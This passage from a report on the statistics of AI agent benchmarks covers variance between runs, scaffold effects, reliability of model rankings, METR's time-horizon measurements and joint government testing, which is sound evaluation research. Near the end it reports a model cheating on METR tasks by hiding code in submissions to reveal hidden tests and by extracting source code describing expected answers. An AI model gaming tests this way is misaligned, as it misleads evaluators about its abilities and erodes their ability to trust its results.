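The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The same formula gives the margin of 0.71 points that Biderman and colleagues report for GPT-NeoX-20B's score of 24.5% on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Few agent benchmarks have more than a few hundred tasks, and halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

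The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten bugs from one software project may share a difficulty, such as an unusual way of running the tests. They then give less information than ten bugs from ten projects, and the real error is larger than the formula gives.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose A solves 310 of 500 tasks (62%) and B solves 290 (58%). A reader who knows only these totals has to combine the two standard errors:

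$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{500} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}.$$

The 4-point lead is only 1.3 times this error, and two equally good agents would finish at least that far apart about 20% of the time. But if both agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can also count how often they disagreed:

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 250 | 60 |
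| A failed | 40 | 150 |

The lead comes entirely from the 100 tasks on which the agents disagreed. If A alone solved *b* tasks and B alone solved *c*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

The same lead is now twice its standard error, which is just enough to pass the usual test of significance.

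Comparing agents task by task helps because a hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that differences between tasks in the same benchmark account for about 33% of the variation in results from nine agent benchmarks, while lasting differences between models account for about 3%. So giving each agent its own random sample of tasks adds a lot of avoidable noise. Publishing only total scores prevents readers from removing this noise.

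### Running the same agent again

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Yonghong Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with an identical set-up, on 15 of τ-bench's retail customer-service tasks. It solved 11 tasks (0.733) the first time and 13 (0.867) the second. Two tasks went from failure to success, and the rest had the same result both times. A second model played the customer, so the customer's replies may have varied too.

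That 13-point change is half the size of the largest scaffold effect in the same study. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another. It solved six tasks only in the first scaffold and two only in the second, and eight flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. The study therefore presents the scaffold effect as an estimate, not an established difference.

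Results on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's runs on the same task scored between 0% and 67.9% of the available points, although the evaluators reset the software to the same state before each run.

The most thorough measurements come from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The temperature was either the one recommended for each model or 0, at which the model always picks its most probable token and should in theory give the same answer every time.

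The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
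| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |

The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points more than the worst, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, three of the six combinations had standard deviations above 1.5 points, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and the other three had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

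Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier in any of the combinations, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who does this for reproducibility may therefore get a less representative score that is no more repeatable.

Runs differ at temperature 0 because of the same tiny rounding differences that occasionally flip a multiple-choice answer. In an agent run, everything the model does later depends on the token that changed. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a web framework, that were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first then looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved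 the task.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is enough to make many published improvements doubtful. Two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A developer who ran an agent five times and published only the best score would, on average, overstate its average score by about 1.7 points.

One older result seems to contradict this, but probably only by chance. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold of that name, reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Scores ranged only from 17.33% to 18.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. But the agent solved partly different tasks each time. The average run solved 18% of the tasks, two runs together solved 24%, and all six together solved 33%. If chance affects each task independently, that much variation in which tasks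 were solved implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points rather than 0.49.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

An agent's result on a task depends partly on how well the task suits it and partly on luck. Let *T* be the variance in the agent's chance of success from one task to the next, and *R* the average variance from luck in a single attempt. The two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard error from a single run already contains both but doesn't show how large each one is. With *r* runs on each of *n* tasks, the standard error becomes

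$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{T + R/r}{n}}.$$

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.23. The standard deviation of 1.1 points over 500 tasks implies that *R* is about 0.06, which leaves 0.17 for *T*. One run gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and ten runs reduce it only to 1.9. Spending the same money on one run of ten times as many tasks would reduce it to 0.7. For a claim about software tasks in general, new tasks are a better use of the money than repeated runs, as long as the evaluator can get them.

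Repeated runs help more when two agents attempt the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. If A and B from the earlier example each have an *R* of 0.06, luck accounts for 0.12 of the 0.198 inside the square brackets. Running each agent three times would lower the standard error of the difference from 2.0 points to 1.5.

If the claim concerns only the benchmark's own tasks, *T* no longer matters and repeated runs are the whole solution. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs:

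$$r \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The table uses the smallest, median and largest σ from the experiment.

| Difference to detect | Runs at σ = 0.7 | Runs at σ = 1.5 | Runs at σ = 1.8 |
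|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, σ would be about three times as large, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take 15 runs instead of 2. A smaller benchmark is cheaper per run, but it saves little overall because the evaluator has to run it more times to detect the same difference.

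Evaluators who have several runs can also report more than the average. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimated chances that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@*k*) and that all of them succeed (written pass^*k*) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

A task solved in 6 of 10 runs has a pass@2 of 0.87 and a pass^2 of 0.33. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so the same ten runs can produce three very different scores. Pass@5 is useful to someone who can check five attempts and keep the one that works. Pass^5 is more relevant to an agent that deals with customers unsupervised. Neither is comparable with another agent's pass@1.

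### Treating the scaffold as a source of error

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview are practically tied in R2E-Gym, at 34.9% and 34.4%, but Devstral-2 leads by 32 points in nano-agent. Adding more runs or tasks in R2E-Gym alone would not reveal that lead.

Hardy and colleagues measure how often this kind of problem affects rankings. They use generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing. It separates, for example, how well a student writes from how strictly an examiner marks. In their analysis, models take the place of students and scaffolds take the place of examiners.

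They start from the log-odds of success, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a chance of success *p*. For model *m* on task *i* in scaffold *a*, they write it as a sum:

$$\eta_{ima} = \beta + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_{im} + u_{ia} + u_{ma}.$$

The single-letter terms describe how easy the task is, how good the model is and how good the scaffold is. The two-letter terms are interactions, and $u_{ma}$ is the model-scaffold interaction. The researchers use thousands of successes and failures to estimate how much each term varies. Any remaining variation goes into a residual, whose variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, in this kind of statistical model.

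If every model attempts the same $n_i$ tasks in the same $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i n_a}}.$$

The numerator is the variance between models, which is the signal. The denominator adds the three kinds of noise that can change the order of the models: variance in how well particular models suit particular tasks, variance in how well they suit particular scaffolds, and residual variance. The formula omits differences in task difficulty and scaffold quality because they shift every model's score equally. They would matter if models ran on different tasks or in different scaffolds, as they do on many leaderboards.

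Take invented variances of 1 for models, 1 for model and task, 0.5 for model and scaffold, and 3.29 for the residual. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066} \approx 0.63.$$

Other designs give these results:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.65 |
| unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 0.67 |
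| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |

With one scaffold, adding tasks cannot raise the reliability above 0.67, because the 0.5 term for model and scaffold stays in the denominator. Splitting about 50 attempts among three scaffolds gives higher reliability than unlimited attempts in one.

Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that the models would have after unlimited tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, an evaluation with a reliability of 0.63 ranks a random pair of models correctly about 79% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.83 does so about 86% of the time. Both percentages are lower for models with similar scores, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

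Someone ranking complete agents is measuring the scaffold too, so its variance counts as signal. If scaffold quality has a variance of 0.5 and the task-scaffold interaction has a variance of 1, the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The noise with 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.106, which gives a reliability of 0.95. Results that rank models rather poorly can therefore still rank agents very well.

### Reliability on nine agent benchmarks

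Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | For models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
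| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of model rankings would rise by less than 0.1 on every benchmark. The two benchmarks with the most tasks, USACO and Online Mind2Web, produce some of the least reliable model rankings, while CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks, produces the most reliable.

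The researchers also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates mostly repeat the reliability estimates, because the published variances fit the model figures in the table only if each model runs in a single scaffold, and in that case the formulas for agreement and reliability are almost the same.

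The table's estimates for single-scaffold comparisons also give a rough idea of how many scaffolds would be enough. If these estimates are accurate, ranking models with a reliability of 0.75 would require about 3 scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, 7 on GAIA and 17 on Online Mind2Web. Almost nobody will run 17 scaffolds, so on a benchmark like Online Mind2Web it makes more sense to publish a ranking of agents rather than models.

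### Savings from pooling benchmarks

If the goal is to find the best model across many kinds of agent work, a model's particular aptitude for one benchmark is another source of noise, and adding tasks from that benchmark does not reduce it. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raises the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

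Pooling also saves money. The leaderboard's full set of runs cost over $47,000, and a more even allocation would reach a similar reliability for about $19,000. A reliability of about 0.71 would take 14 tasks per benchmark and cost $8,144, 83% less than the full set.

They tested the idea by repeatedly picking a few tasks at random from each benchmark and ranking the models again. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking and put the same model first 83% of the time. With 30 tasks, the figures were 0.98 and 99%. This is good evidence that most of the tasks were redundant for the ranking, but not that the full ranking is right, because the smaller samples use the same scaffolds as the leaderboard.

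A better check is to compare the results with benchmarks that were not used to make the estimates. The adjusted ranking of the models agreed with four such benchmarks more closely than a ranking by average score did, with a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 against 0.46. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

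Pooling tasks across domains does not help someone choosing a model to fix software, because including web navigation or customer service tasks would make the score a worse measure of how well the model fixes software.

### How far to trust these estimates

Six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. Two scaffolds give only a rough estimate of how much scaffolds vary. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true value could be close to zero or moderate. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard runs from 0.631 to 0.947. These two intervals do not overlap, which supports the conclusion that agreement differs between benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks between these two is much less certain.

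The scaffolds are not a random sample either. On most of the benchmarks, one is general-purpose and the other was made for the task. The general-purpose one barely worked with some models on SWE-bench. Such failures count as interaction between model and scaffold, so they lower the estimated reliability. A developer who would never use a scaffold that fails with their model could fairly object that the average over both scaffolds is irrelevant. Hardy and colleagues accept that their results hold only for these models and scaffolds, or for others like them. An evaluator should include only scaffolds that a competent user might choose.

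Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. A benchmark that easily separates a weak model from a strong one can still fail to separate five leading models, because the variance between models, which is the numerator of the reliability ratio, is smaller among them. Adding a few obsolete models to a leaderboard would raise its reliability without making the ranking of the top models any more trustworthy.

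The calculations use log-odds, which exaggerate small differences between scores near zero. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, so the benchmark looks more reliable than it would on the percentage scale. The leaderboard also had too few repeated runs for the researchers to separate luck from the other parts of the residual. An evaluator can use their formula to decide whether to add tasks or scaffolds, but needs measurements like those of Bjarnason and colleagues to decide whether to add runs.

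These figures all concern rankings. Judging whether a model scores above 50% also requires accounting for hard tasks and weak scaffolds that lower every model's score. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and concluded that the data were too noisy to support any of them.

### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator with a limited budget can go through these steps:

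1. Write down the claim, and the smallest difference that would change a decision. A claim about agents needs one scaffold per agent. A claim about models needs several scaffolds, and all models have to run in all of them.
2. Spend about a tenth of the money on a pilot. Run each model twice on 20 or so practice tasks in each scaffold. This shows what an attempt costs and whether a scaffold fails with one of the models. It also gives a rough value for luck: *R* is half the share of tasks whose result changed between the two runs. In the τ-bench case, 2 of 15 tasks changed, so *R* would be about 0.07.
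3. For a claim about models, pay for two or three scaffolds of different designs before adding tasks. If the money doesn't cover every task in every scaffold, pick a random subset of tasks and use it throughout.
4. Run as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. Repeat runs only when the tasks have run out or when consistency is part of the claim, and give every agent the same number.
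5. For each task, average each model's results over runs and scaffolds, and subtract one model's average from the other's. The standard error of the overall lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Publish the lead in each scaffold separately too.

Suppose $3,000 is left after the pilot, an attempt costs $2, and the benchmark has 250 tasks. The budget covers 750 attempts for each of two competitors. To compare two agents, the evaluator would run every task three times with each agent. To compare two models, the evaluator would run every task once with each model in each of three scaffolds.

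With the variances from the earlier example, the comparison of agents would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points. If a difference of 2 points would change the decision, the evaluator can tell before spending the budget that it is too small.

If two models each had an even chance of leading in each scaffold, one of them would still lead in all three scaffolds 25% of the time. An evaluator who sees this result can report a lead in these three scaffolds, with their names and versions, but has little basis for predicting which model would lead in a fourth.

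## Comparing published autonomy scores

An autonomy evaluation tests how well an agent can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators publish the results to rank models and to judge whether a model is becoming dangerous. Someone comparing two published scores can't choose the scaffold or add more runs, so they have to find out what each evaluator did and estimate how much the differences could have changed the scores.

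### What shared software standardises

Evaluators now share much of their software, which removes some accidental differences. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, developed an open-source evaluation harness called Inspect. METR moved its autonomy tests to Inspect from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023. Epoch AI also uses Inspect, and based its versions of two benchmarks on Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tasks. Inspect's log viewer shows every exchange with the model, the token counts and the scoring of each answer.

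The run command for Harbor, Terminal-Bench's evaluation harness, includes the benchmark's exact version, as in Terminal-Bench's example `terminal-bench@4.0.0`. A saved command therefore shows which tasks the agent faced. HAL's evaluation harness standardises how scaffolds connect to it.

None of this software decides how to run a test. METR and Epoch AI both use Inspect, but their policies have little in common:

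| | METR's time horizons | Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | software, machine-learning and security work, partly private | 198 public science questions |
| Set-up | a scaffold picked for each model, with fixes for spurious failures | the same prompting method for every model, with no standing instructions |
| Budget | 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 | one written answer |
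| Runs | 6 per task | 16 for most models |
| Correct answer in the wrong format | METR has re-scored such runs | no points |

Epoch AI's strict rule explains why Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. These two teams run different tests, but they could use Inspect to run the same benchmark with policies that differ just as much. "Evaluated with Inspect" therefore doesn't identify a set-up any better than "evaluated with lm-evaluation-harness" does.

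### How METR turns tasks into a time horizon

METR expresses autonomy in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself usually works several times faster than the human on tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

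1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. It tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time.
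4. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, several people review the flagged runs, and METR corrects the scores.
5. It fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If a task takes a human a time *t* and the agent's 50% horizon is *h*, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with a horizon of two hours and β = 1 would solve 89% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, since 1/(1 + 30/120) = 0.8.

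The curve describes averages, so two agents with the same horizon might succeed on different tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Reporting two time horizons in hours doesn't make them comparable if they come from different task suites. METR's horizons depend on its tasks and on the people who attempted them. Those people had little prior knowledge of each project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knew the project well could probably work faster. METR also expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

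Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

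### New tasks and new software at once

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its measurements, moving to Inspect and revising the tasks at the same time. Making both changes at once would normally make it impossible to tell which one affected the scores. According to METR (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could easily cheat or the scoring contained errors.

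Of the 53 changed tasks, 40 had new definitions, which would require new runs under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule. The other 13 had only a new estimate of how long the task takes a human, a kind of correction that doesn't exist for an ordinary benchmark. The evaluator can keep the agent's runs and grades for these tasks and only has to fit the curve again.

METR separated the two causes by running five models on the old tasks in Inspect. These are the 50% horizons in minutes:

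| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | – | 214 |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17%, and the new tasks then raised it by 55%. For Opus 4.5, the move lowered it by 7% and the new tasks raised it by 19%. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

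The new software still had some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them. Only 3 individual tasks showed a significant difference, no more than chance would produce among so many. When METR ran o3 on the new tasks, its time horizon was nearly the same in both systems, at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

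GPT-5 has no figure in the middle column, so we can't tell how much of its 55% gain came from the change in tasks and how much from the change in software. This matters for comparisons with Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's under the old version and 1.5 times as long under the new one. Comparing Opus 4.5's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give a ratio of 1.4, and comparing its new figure with GPT-5's old one would give 2.3.

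METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models of their time. For the trend since 2019, METR combined old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the rest and again found that horizons doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2023, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks slightly changed what it measures, but that the better suite is worth this change.

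The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR takes most of its measurements in two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model repeatedly acts and then sees the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals so that the scaffold carries out only the best one. Critics suspected that METR would measure longer horizons with commercial scaffolds, which companies have put much more effort into developing.

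In February 2026, a METR researcher tested this with two models. METR (2026) already had horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. All of them used Inspect. The researcher then compared the horizons in resampled versions of the data:

- Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie.
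- Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so METR's own scaffold was ahead in most samples, though not by a statistically significant margin.

To avoid testing a broken scaffold, the researcher told both agents how many tokens remained, retried requests that timed out, and read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse. Some of those failures occurred because the scoring code rejected correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored the affected runs. The researcher also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, because its success rate had not clearly levelled off, but the horizon hardly changed.

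HAL's large scaffold effects don't contradict this, because some models barely worked in its general-purpose scaffold, while all of METR's combinations worked reasonably well. Users of Claude Code and Codex normally check in on the agent, so these scaffolds also have strengths that METR's tasks don't use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, though the tasks had no user to respond.

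The test covered only two models, and the researcher concedes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. The researcher doubts that the horizon would more than double. Still, a doubling could change a ranking, since the horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 differ by a factor of only 1.5.

METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. So METR had measured each model in the scaffold that seemed to suit it, and had given GPT-5 twice as many tokens. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but it doesn't compare the models in a fixed scaffold. GPT-5 would probably have trailed by more if METR had run both models in ReAct.

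### Horizons that depend on the analysis

A time horizon can change without any new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR (2026), the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. METR attributes the larger effect on recent models to its task suite, since the latest models solve most of the tasks and leave few failures to fit the curve to. Comparing published horizons therefore requires knowing when METR calculated them as well as which tasks it used.

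METR has published two slightly different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same version of its tasks. Its report on the model gives 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Its January 2026 table lists 173 minutes for the old suite, with a range from 81 to 411. The 11-minute difference is much smaller than either range.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. METR's analysis treats each task's time as exactly known, even if it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, relaxed this assumption and found that the confidence intervals grew by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon. An error that makes every model's horizon 40% too short would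 barely affect the estimated growth rate, but it could change whether a model is judged to have passed eight hours.

The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The best METR horizon in Epoch AI's table of results, 17 hours and 25 minutes, exceeds that limit.

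Cheating can be an even bigger problem. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the environment or uses a method the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

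Suppose an agent completes 6 of 10 eight-hour tasks, 3 of them by cheating. An evaluator could count those three as successes, count them as failures or leave them out:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success | 6/10 = 60% |
| Failure | 3/10 = 30% |
| Excluded | 3/7 = 43% |

The first rule suggests a horizon above eight hours, and the others suggest one below it. METR says its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on such choices and on how much cheating it detects. It also believes the scaffold's prompts can influence how often models cheat. If so, two evaluators can't make their results comparable just by agreeing on how to count cheated runs, because their prompts may have led to different amounts of cheating.

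By November 2026, models had improved so much that METR was struggling to measure their abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newer evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### What national institutes found when they tested together

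Government institutes have tried to align their methods by running tests jointly. The International Network, which includes UK AISI, held its third joint exercise in 2025, the first to focus on agents. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They focused more on what disturbs the measurements than on the scores, and did not name the models.

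According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members ran the exercise's tests of hacking skills, namely its AI Office, the UK and Australia. They tested two open models, E and F, on the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a common baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings.

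Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while model E's accuracy hardly changed. Model F also gave up quickly, whereas model E kept going and was more likely to reach the token limit, but achieved little by continuing. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes for either model.

The institutes recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks and choosing the best settings for each model. This helps an evaluator find out what a model can do. But if one team tunes the temperature for model F and another leaves it at 0.7, their scores for model F are not comparable, even though both teams started from the same baseline.

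The environment was harder to align than the settings. The models encountered faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed half of a benchmark's tasks, that would be 6.5% to 20% of all tasks. The faults probably lowered scores by less than this, since the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the institutes could not rule out that they had underestimated the models.

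The other part of the exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the institutes had to change the tasks before they could run them. Many tasks came from tests for chatbots, so the institutes turned requests for instructions into requests for action. Some benchmarks had used a language model to imitate the tools, and its replies varied from run to run. The institutes wrote fixed versions by hand so that agents would see the same tool results in every language. They also had to agree on which parts of the tools' code to translate.

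A score on these adapted tasks is therefore not comparable with one on AgentHarm or ToolEmu, two of the benchmarks they came from, even if a report uses those names. The pass rate also mixes safety with ability. An agent that can't operate its tools fails an ambiguous but harmless task, just as one that leaks a password does. The published formula includes runs that broke for technical reasons in the total number of tasks but never counts them as passes, which also makes an agent look less safe.

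The institutes used two language models as graders and had people check the grades. One model's grades differed from the human grades on about 23% of the tasks, and the other's on about 28%. For most languages, the models were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Human graders gave the agents pass rates of around 40% in English, so replacing them with a lenient model could easily change a score more than switching languages would.

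### A worked example: Grok 4

To compare two published scores fully, readers need to know the scaffold, budget, environment, task version, grader and number of runs for both. Evaluators seldom publish all six. For example, Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in an outside test using SWE-agent, and 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold. The benchmark tests bug-fixing, which is narrower than autonomy, but the agent still has to work through each task alone.

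The pair comes from a table by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, whose stated sources for scaffold effects on this benchmark are reports by Vals AI and Anthropic. The xAI figure is thus second-hand. The earlier evidence on each factor gives a rough idea of how much the missing details could matter:

| Factor | What the table gives | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | names, but no versions | up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on this benchmark |
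| Budget | undisclosed | unknown |
| Environment | undisclosed | about 1.5 points from extra memory, in Anthropic's experiment |
| Task version and selection | undisclosed | about 3.3 points if xAI had run 477 of the 500 tasks, as OpenAI did for o3, and the agent would have failed the rest |
| Grader | undisclosed | unknown, particularly if only one evaluator removed cheated runs |
| Number of runs | undisclosed | about 1.7 points if xAI had published the best of five |

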